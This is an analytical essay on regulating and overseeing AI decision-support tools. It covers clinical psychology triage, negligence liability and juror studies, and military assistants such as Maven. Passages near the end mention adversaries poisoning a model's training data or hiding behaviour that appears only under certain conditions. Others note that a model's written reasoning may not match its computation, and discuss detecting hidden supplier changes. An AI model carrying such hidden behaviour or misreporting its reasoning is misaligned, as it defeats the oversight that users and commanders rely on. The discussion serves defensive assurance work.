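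The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It wants the MHRA to authorise new models in stages, starting under close supervision, and to monitor them for as long as they are in use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) likens the first stage to a learner driver's L-plates. The Commission also recommends stronger enforcement powers and public access to safety information about individual products. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Manufacturers and services have no new legal duties until the government changes the rules.

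The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). People satisfied with the rules had less reason to respond, so the share of all clinicians who think this may be lower.

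Continuous monitoring of an AI tool will catch clinicians who have become less watchful only if someone also measures what they do with the tool's advice. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that the MHRA has opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale, so it would suit a trial that planted errors among real recommendations to see whether clinicians notice them.

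### Psychologists' professional rules

Professional rules apply to psychologists whatever the legal status of their software. Under the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology, psychologists should explain their use of AI to clients, obtain informed consent, check the output for accuracy, and make the final decision themselves. Much of this follows from the association's older ethics code, under which psychologists were already responsible for interpreting a test even if an automated service scored it, and had to choose such services on evidence of validity. A psychologist who cannot obtain a validation study for a scoring tool therefore has a professional reason to refuse it.

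In Britain, the Health and Care Professions Council regulates practitioner psychologists by law and can stop them from practising. It requires them to obtain consent, work within the limits of their competence and keep their skills up to date. The British Psychological Society, a membership body, sets out four principles in its 2021 code: respect, competence, responsibility and integrity. It also tells members to consider the need to maintain their technical and practical skills.

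| Rule | Who has to do what | Status in December 2026 | Reliance or skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's four conditions | Developers let professionals review the basis of advice, or follow device rules | Law in force, guidance not binding | Reliance |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapists review and approve treatment plans drafted by AI | In force | Reliance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers design for oversight, and users' organisations appoint competent overseers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Reliance, and skill only through "competence" |
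| UK device rules | Manufacturers declare or prove that a product meets the requirements | In force, with reforms accepted | Mainly the product |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturers and services identify and control hazards | In force in England | Either, if the team lists it as a hazard |
| Psychologists' codes | Psychologists stay competent, obtain consent and take responsibility | In force | Both |

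The professional codes address skill most directly, but they largely leave psychologists to judge their own skill. Such self-assessment is unreliable, as the novice counsellors showed. The codes also do not settle whether psychologists must be able to do a task unaided if they always have software for it. A regulator could settle this for suicide risk assessment, where staff may need the skill immediately.

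### Four cases

In an English negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the clinician's care fell below the required standard and that this caused harm. Under *Bolam* (1957), care meets that standard if a responsible body of the clinician's profession would have accepted it. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that professional opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises that both cases still apply to care involving AI, but that no court has yet clarified how.

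Suppose a family doctor refers a man who has been giving away his possessions and needs to be seen urgently. A psychologist uses software to help rank the referral.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice: "urgent"** | He is seen quickly. If he still comes to harm, a claim about the ranking is weak | He waits. The record shows a warning that she overruled |
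| **Wrong advice: "routine"** | He waits. She and the software made the same mistake | He is seen quickly, and there is probably nothing to sue over |

A psychologist who rejected correct advice was not necessarily negligent, because competent psychologists can disagree about how urgent a letter is. The court would ask whether a responsible group of psychologists could have ranked the letter as routine, knowing what she knew, including the warning and how often such warnings are wrong. A reason she wrote down at the time would help her far more than one she gave two years later.

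If the clinician followed wrong advice, blaming the software will probably not protect her from liability. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026), a news report for doctors, describes advice from medical defence organisations that clinicians must treat AI as "just another tool". Much would depend on whether she could have noticed the mistake. If the letter mentioned the possessions and she read only the score, the fault is largely hers. If the software dropped the second page of the letter before she saw it, the supplier or the service is more to blame.

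In both harmful cases, the patient must still show that an earlier appointment would probably have prevented the harm. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's account of a statement by legal experts, the existing tests of causation are expected to remain in many AI claims. Suppose a prompt appointment would have cut the risk of a suicide attempt from 10% to 6%. Of every ten patients who attempted suicide after a delay, about four would have avoided it with prompt care. That is less than half, so a claim based only on these figures would fail the ordinary test. If prompt care would have cut the risk to 4%, about six in ten would have avoided an attempt, and the claim could succeed. Since nobody knows these figures for most psychological care, patients harmed by a negligent ranking may often get no compensation, whoever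 was at fault.

### Who pays

A psychologist employed by the NHS rarely pays damages herself, because her employer is liable for her negligence at work and NHS Resolution's schemes cover the claim. This applies even if she used an AI tool without approval, although the schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. She may still face a complaint and an investigation by her professional regulator, and have to live with knowing that a patient came to harm. A psychologist in private practice depends on her own insurance.

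Clyde & Co expect that NHS trusts, as employers, will also be responsible for choosing appropriate tools and training staff to use them. A trust that loses a claim can try to recover money from the developer through a contractual indemnity or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. NHS Resolution warns that a poor contract could leave the trust with extra liabilities.

Patients could in principle sue the manufacturer under product liability law, which does not require them to prove negligence. But the Medical Protection Society, which defends clinicians, argued in a 2026 report that UK law does not clearly treat AI systems as products. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* describes the society's concern that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system. NHS Resolution says that product liability law may also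 not cover delayed harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

In guidance last updated in September 2026, NHS Resolution describes clinical AI as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks NHS bodies to report possible claims early. The guidance does not give the number of claims that have involved AI. NHS Resolution considers claims against NHS organisations far more likely than claims against developers, so the first cases to shape the law will probably concern how hospitals and their staff used a tool.

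The guidance also recommends recording which version of each tool was in use and why clinicians followed or overrode its advice. Requiring reasons for both is sensible, because otherwise agreeing with the tool would be easier than overriding it. But a one-minute note on each of 6,000 referrals would take 100 hours a year, so the service might ask for a full reason only when the tool's advice differs from the psychologist's first judgement, whichever she finally follows.

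### How jurors judge clinicians who override AI

Juries decide many malpractice trials in the United States, and experiments suggest they may punish clinicians for overriding AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what an AI system had found.

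| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its alarms were false | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI faced clearly more legal risk than one who had used no AI. When the radiologist and the AI missed the same thing, the radiologist's risk was not clearly lower than without AI, since the small differences could be due to chance.

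Clinicians who expect this reaction have a reason to follow every alarm. Ryan and colleagues suggested that fear of blame might explain why physicians so readily accepted recommendations to treat, and that fear looks reasonable given these results. Following every alarm means that other patients undergo unnecessary tests or wait longer because someone else moved ahead of them.

Information about false alarms greatly reduced the effect in the brain-bleed case. The smaller drop in the cancer case could be due to chance. These results give services a legal reason to measure their tools' positive predictive value. A jury that hears about one correct suicide alert should also hear how many of the tool's other alerts were false.

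In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient came to harm. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But the physician gained no similar protection by rejecting AI advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead. This is uncomfortable because unusual advice may be the kind that a clinician should question.

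In both experiments, participants read a short account and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The results are also weak evidence about England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims.

### Whether the clinician should be responsible

Safety arguments for decision support often end with the assurance that a human decides. Critics object that this can shift blame to the person least able to inspect the tool. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check the results of an AI process before making a decision. A psychologist can check a score against what she knows about the patient, but she cannot check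 how the software reached it. She also did not choose the supplier or how many referrals she receives.

The usual reply is that a patient needs an identifiable person who answers for the decision. According to Sánchez, a named, licensed clinician is accountable for unaided reasoning, whereas accountability for algorithmic support is spread among developers, the organisations that deploy a tool and its users. If each can blame another, the patient may get neither an explanation nor compensation. The clinician is also the only one who has met the patient, and would have less reason to watch for bad advice if she bore no responsibility for following it.

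The public seems to want a human to oversee AI tools. In workshops that the Health Foundation ran for the Commission with 78 people, human oversight was a critical condition for using AI in care. But this does not mean the public wants clinicians to be liable for a tool's defects.

The reply justifies holding the clinician responsible for her own decision, but not for every cause of a bad outcome. No doctor could have discovered from her own patients how many sepsis cases the Epic model missed, but Epic and the hospital had the data to find out. A psychologist who ignores a patient's suicide plan because the software gives a low risk score can fairly be held responsible, since she could have acted on the plan without understanding the software.

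Several organisations now want to divide responsibility for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association brief that assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The UK Commission wants contracts to set out which risks the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after deployment. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the Medical Protection Society does not want the NHS to avoid AI, but it objects to doctors automatically absorbing liability for tools that others supplied. The Society defends doctors, so it has an interest in that position.

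Dividing responsibility could make claims harder for patients if they had to work out which organisation to sue. The NHS arrangement largely avoids this, because the patient can claim against the trust, which can then pursue the supplier. It works less well for a small private practice, which has little power to negotiate an indemnity from a large software company, so clearer product liability law would help there.

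A service that makes a psychologist responsible for catching a tool's errors must also enable her to catch them. She needs the tool's error rates, enough time to read each referral letter, and the authority to overrule the tool's ranking. If she has six minutes for each referral and her manager questions every override, the service has created conditions in which she will miss errors, and it should be held accountable for that.

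## What carries over to advisory assistants in defence

Military staff also use software that offers advice and leaves the decision to them. It summarises intelligence, picks out vehicles in satellite images, ranks possible targets, drafts plans and advises commanders on what to do next. One widely used example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes an eight-hour course for soldiers who will use Maven to help commanders make faster and better-informed decisions. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, as its communications agency, NCIA, announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026, as Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

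Newer tools do more of the planning. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action. Its developers want to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

These assistants differ from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a further human decision, but the difference can be small. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that Maven had gone from identifying a target to proposing a course of action to "actioning that target", all in one system. Maven is still decision support if a person approves each step, but a person who approves a target in three seconds exercises very little judgement.

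### What medicine borrowed from defence

Medicine has also drawn lessons from defence. In *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, Wu, Davis and Bell (2012) reviewed 27 works from other fields, nine of them about defence, to find ideas for improving clinical tools. They compared emergency triage with an air force command centre deciding which troops get air support first, and diagnosis from incomplete symptoms with planning against an enemy who is not fully predictable.

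They drew on this literature to recommend, among other things, that clinical tools show their reasoning and present several scenarios, including ones in which a treatment fails or has side effects. Military planners use such scenarios to find a plan that will still work if their assumptions are wrong. Miller's evaluative AI later took a similar approach.

The review makes the two fields look more alike than they are. Wu and colleagues added the word "commander" to their defence search to exclude low-level tactical decisions, which they thought would not apply to physicians. But many users of a system like Maven are analysts who look for objects in images, whose work is closer to a radiologist's than to a general's. The review also did not test whether the borrowed features helped clinicians.

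### Measuring people and tools together

The strongest military support for a clinical lesson comes from a test of the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which adapts the standards that US intelligence agencies use to judge analysts' reports. Its nine criteria include whether a system identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty, considers alternatives and argues logically. Users rate each criterion from 1 to 4, so the total ranges from 9 to 36.

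Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two tools, each with one version meant to score high on MAST and another meant to score low. Airport security officers used a face-matching tool to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Intelligence analysts wrote a report on the cause of a fictional terrorist threat, using a tool that summarised documents.

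| | Officers, high-MAST version (73) | Officers, low-MAST version (73) | Analysts, high-MAST version (11) | Analysts, low-MAST version (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST score | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

The high-MAST versions scored higher, as intended, and people who gave a tool a high MAST score tended to trust it more. But neither group performed significantly better with the high-MAST version, and the officers took longer over each decision with it, 13.3 seconds compared with 11.3. With only 23 analysts, the study could have missed a large difference in the quality of their reports.

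The face-matching software was right about 60% of the time on difficult pairs and more than 95% of the time on easy ones. Half the pairs were difficult, so the software alone would have been right about 78% of the time overall. Trained officers working with it did no better.

The link between MAST and trust may also be weaker than it looks. Participants rated both after finishing the task, so someone who simply liked the tool could have rated it highly on both. Two of the researchers had helped to develop MAST. Salehi and colleagues say that high scores may not improve joint performance, but they still recommend MAST for designing systems that people will trust. A defence ministry that used it as an acceptance test could buy tools that its staff trust more without performing any better with them.

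The clinical lesson therefore carries over well to defence. A high score for the tool, or high trust among its users, cannot replace a test of how often users working with the tool get the answer right.

### Automation bias in soldiers and civilians

Militaries have relied both too much and too little on automated systems. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to the system's misidentification of aircraft and partly to an organisational habit of leaving it on its automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane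 as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Accidents like these cannot show how common either mistake is, so Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

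People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice more often than those with the least or the most. The estimated rates were 25% for the moderate group, 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

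That conclusion is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these rates combine right and wrong advice. Participants had also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice planes, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to advice. Very few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 answered both of the researchers' factual questions correctly, so the right-hand end of the curve is based on little data.

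Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

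Cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice planes right compared with 52%, but the adjustment suggests that this doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest might be due to military training or to the three years between the two surveys, when ChatGPT appeared and many people saw for themselves that AI makes mistakes. Kahn and colleagues think the gap in time matters little, but they accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

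The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. A military service would want its staff to respond as the cadets did, if the description is true. In this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because advisers described either way were equally likely to be wrong.

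Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. These figures are doubtful. The cadets' analysis covers 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which they saw AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer was counted as having rejected correct advice.

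### The Australian shooting experiments

Researchers funded by the Australian Army found no sign of automation bias in a different kind of task. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee officers 12 short video clips each. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Someone of unknown allegiance appeared, carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

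Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to whether trainees made the correct choice, which the researchers defined by the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The object the person was holding mattered far more. In one of the two scenes, the published estimates for the clearer footage imply that trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes but apparently did not. In the other scene, trainees were right about 95% of the time in the clearer footage, so the labels had little room to help.

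Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, goes too far in concluding that some of the ethical concern about such software is premature. The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate effect. A tool whose labels gunners ignore, leaving a common fatal error uncorrected, is also a reason for concern, especially if an army has bought it to protect civilians.

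The trainees could see the person on the screen for themselves, but a commander who reads a summary of intercepted messages cannot check it by looking. The commander is in much the same position as a psychologist who reads a chatbot's report before meeting the patient. Neither experiment tested that situation or involved serving officers. The evidence supports testing military staff with planted errors, as clinics should test theirs, rather than assuming that they will defer to a machine or that their training will protect them.

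### Unaided skill and moral deskilling

No experiment has measured whether military staff lose analytical skill after months of using an assistant. The closest evidence is still the research on airline pilots. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list deskilling among the risks of military decision support, but say only that it may happen.

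Even if everyone keeps their skills, a headquarters could struggle without its software. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which a US Army unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If Maven fails, those 20 people cannot do the same amount of work, however skilled they are. In the invented referral service, by contrast, 12 psychologists could read a day's letters by hand in a few hours. The clinical advice to preserve unaided skill therefore carries over only in part, because an armed force also has to decide which tasks it would drop in an outage.

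Some military ethicists worry about a different loss. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor described "moral deskilling", in which people get worse at making ethical judgements because technology takes over the occasions for practising them. Dobos and colleagues explain the idea through a view of ethics that goes back to Aristotle, in which people learn by repeated practice to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it, reach a judgement and act on it. An officer who always receives a target list with the civilian risk already estimated gets less practice at noticing that a building might be a school. The lack of this skill would matter most when the software had no advice to give, and perhaps also after the officer left the army.

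Moral judgement may not fade in this way. An officer still has to approve the strike, and might think harder about it with more time and a better estimate of who is nearby. Vallor's paper also considers moral upskilling. Officers who use targeting software still practise moral judgement in everyday life, though deciding whether to report a friend's mistake may be poor practice for deciding whether to bomb a bridge.

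The idea remains untested in soldiers. The Australian experiment measured each trainee in one session, so it could not detect a decline. A proper test would randomly assign officers to a year of exercises with or without an assistant, then have them all work unaided on cases with easily missed ethical problems, such as an ambulance parked behind a command post. Military lawyers could score the answers without knowing which officers had trained with the assistant.

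Armed forces are well placed to run such a test because they spend much of their time training and can switch an assistant off during an exercise with little harm. Exercises also let staff practise checking the assistant's output. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes students who met during an exercise to review an AI's forecast of how the enemy would react.

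### Assurance claims for a named use

The US military uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A claim that "Maven is safe" would therefore cover too many tasks and places to mean much. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that an objection to one kind of military AI system may not apply to another, so critics and developers should say which system they mean and what people will use it for.

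CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, gives three practical reasons for limiting claims in this way. AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Flexible systems without a clear purpose can confuse their operators. Predictions that follow from physical laws, such as where a shell will land, are much safer than predictions of what people will do.

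A usable claim might therefore read: "When analysts at this headquarters use the current software to find artillery in summer drone footage of open farmland, they and the tool together mistake no more than one in 500 civilian vehicles for artillery." The headquarters could test this with footage whose contents it already knows. The result would not cover snow, cities or a new version.

It is much harder to write such a claim for a tool that predicts whether an enemy will retreat. CSET calls this kind of uncertainty irreducible. An army could count how often the tool's forecasts come true in exercises, but the enemy in those exercises is played by its own officers. The lesson from clinical assurance carries over well to recognising objects and badly to forecasting decisions. This conclusion rests on argument, since nobody has tested whether narrower claims make military decisions safer.

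### What does not transfer

Patients sometimes mislead clinicians, but unlike an enemy, they don't study the software to find out how to defeat it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe adversaries who corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings, or hide behaviour in it that appears only under certain conditions. Suppose a tool recognises 99 of 100 kinds of decoy tank. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, it would be 99% accurate. Once the enemy discovered which kind fooled the tool, it would build only that kind, and the tool would fail almost every time. Military tests therefore need to include people who are trying to defeat the tool, and need to be repeated as the enemy learns.

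Outcomes are also harder to learn in defence. The Michigan researchers could check Epic's sepsis model because their hospital held both the alerts and the patients' records. After an air strike, the attacker may never find out who was in the building, and may classify what it does find out. Outside researchers then cannot check the supplier's figures, and an officer can go on trusting a tool without learning of its mistakes.

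Major decisions are also too rare to give a reliable error rate. If a commander takes a tool's advice on 20 major operations without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. It would take about 300 operations without a serious error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%. Error rates for identifying aircraft or vehicles are much easier to measure, because analysts do this thousands of times.

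Rank can discourage people from questioning advice. A junior psychiatrist may hesitate to contradict software that a senior colleague likes, and a lieutenant has more reason to hesitate because soldiers have a legal duty to obey orders. It might help if staff recorded their own judgement before seeing the software's advice or hearing the commander's view.

Time pressure is also often worse in defence. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave commanders in the 2026 war with Iran information within minutes that once took hours or days. Staff can use the time saved to check their work or to attack more targets. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to assess 1,000 targets in a day, they would have less than 15 minutes of one person's time for each, even if they did nothing else. The FDA's view that clinicians cannot properly review advice for time-critical decisions would apply to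 much of this work.

The greatest difference may be who suffers from a mistake. Wu and colleagues compare an air attack near a populated area with a choice of chemotherapy, because both involve weighing benefits against harm. But a cancer patient receives both the benefit and the harm and can refuse treatment, whereas civilians near a target have no choice about an attack that benefits the attacker. They also seldom have a realistic way to complain or sue afterwards. Complaints and negligence claims give a hospital some reason to find its errors, so an army needs to create a similar incentive itself, for instance by having investigators outside the chain of command review strikes.

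### Proposed safeguards

Policy on military AI has concentrated on weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action, and they want the Pentagon to update it. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers military AI generally, and its principles include human responsibility, understanding and reliability. These policies don't specify how much wrong advice staff must be able to catch, and neither do the EU's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI.

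CSET's proposals are more specific. Commanders would decide when and where staff may use a tool, operators would have to qualify, and units would recertify regularly. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer who records incidents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways concentrate on accountability. They want a named person to be answerable for each engagement and a human to review every target that AI generates.

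In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) are more sceptical of control over the technology. They argue that more human oversight of AI will not by itself prevent misuse, and that armed forces have to change their headquarters, training and careers so that commanders can work with AI and challenge it. This resembles the clinical finding that the way people work with a tool can matter as much as its accuracy. But the proposals are so broad that it is hard to tell whether an army has carried them out.

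| Defence proposal | Closest clinical safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified operators and recertified units (CSET) | Regular tests of the people who grade images for diabetic eye disease | An exam may test knowledge of the tool and not whether staff reject its errors |
| Responsible AI officer and incident records (CSET) | Clinical safety officer and hazard log | Nobody can record a mistake that nobody discovers |
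| A named person answerable for each engagement (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | A licensed clinician who makes the final decision | That person may take the blame for faults that only the supplier could find |
| Human review of every AI-generated target (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Illinois therapists' approval of AI-drafted treatment plans | A quick glance could count as a review |
| Readable records of the model's reasoning (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Explanations and references beside a recommendation | The written reasoning may not match what the model computed |
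| Changes to headquarters, training and careers (Balis and O'Neill) | Changes to clinical workflow | Success is hard to measure |

CSET's demand for formal qualification is stricter than most clinical practice, where professionals seldom have to pass an exam on a particular tool. Actual military training is much lighter. Clowser's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* lists a six-hour course for basic operators and a two-hour overview for senior leaders. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training, so six hours may be enough to learn to operate the system but not to catch its errors. Senior leaders approve the largest decisions but get the least training, so they would be good candidates for a test with planted errors.

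### Control over the supplier's model

A clinic mainly needs its supplier to announce updates so it can repeat its tests. A defence ministry may also fear that the supplier will change or restrict a model for reasons of its own. That fear was at issue in a 2026 US court dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude is reportedly part of Maven, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

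The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court as retaliation for its speech. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

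The government's concern is partly justified, whatever the merits of this case, because an army cannot safely plan around a tool that someone else can alter or withdraw during an operation. But a supplier that cannot change its model cannot quickly fix a weakness that an enemy finds. Any supplier that frequently updates its model has some influence over it, so the same concern could apply to Anthropic's competitors.

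An assurance case for a military assistant should therefore state who can change the model, who must approve changes, and how users would notice an unapproved change. A headquarters could withhold a fixed set of test cases from the supplier and run them every day. This would catch a general decline in quality, but probably not a hidden change that affects only one kind of target.
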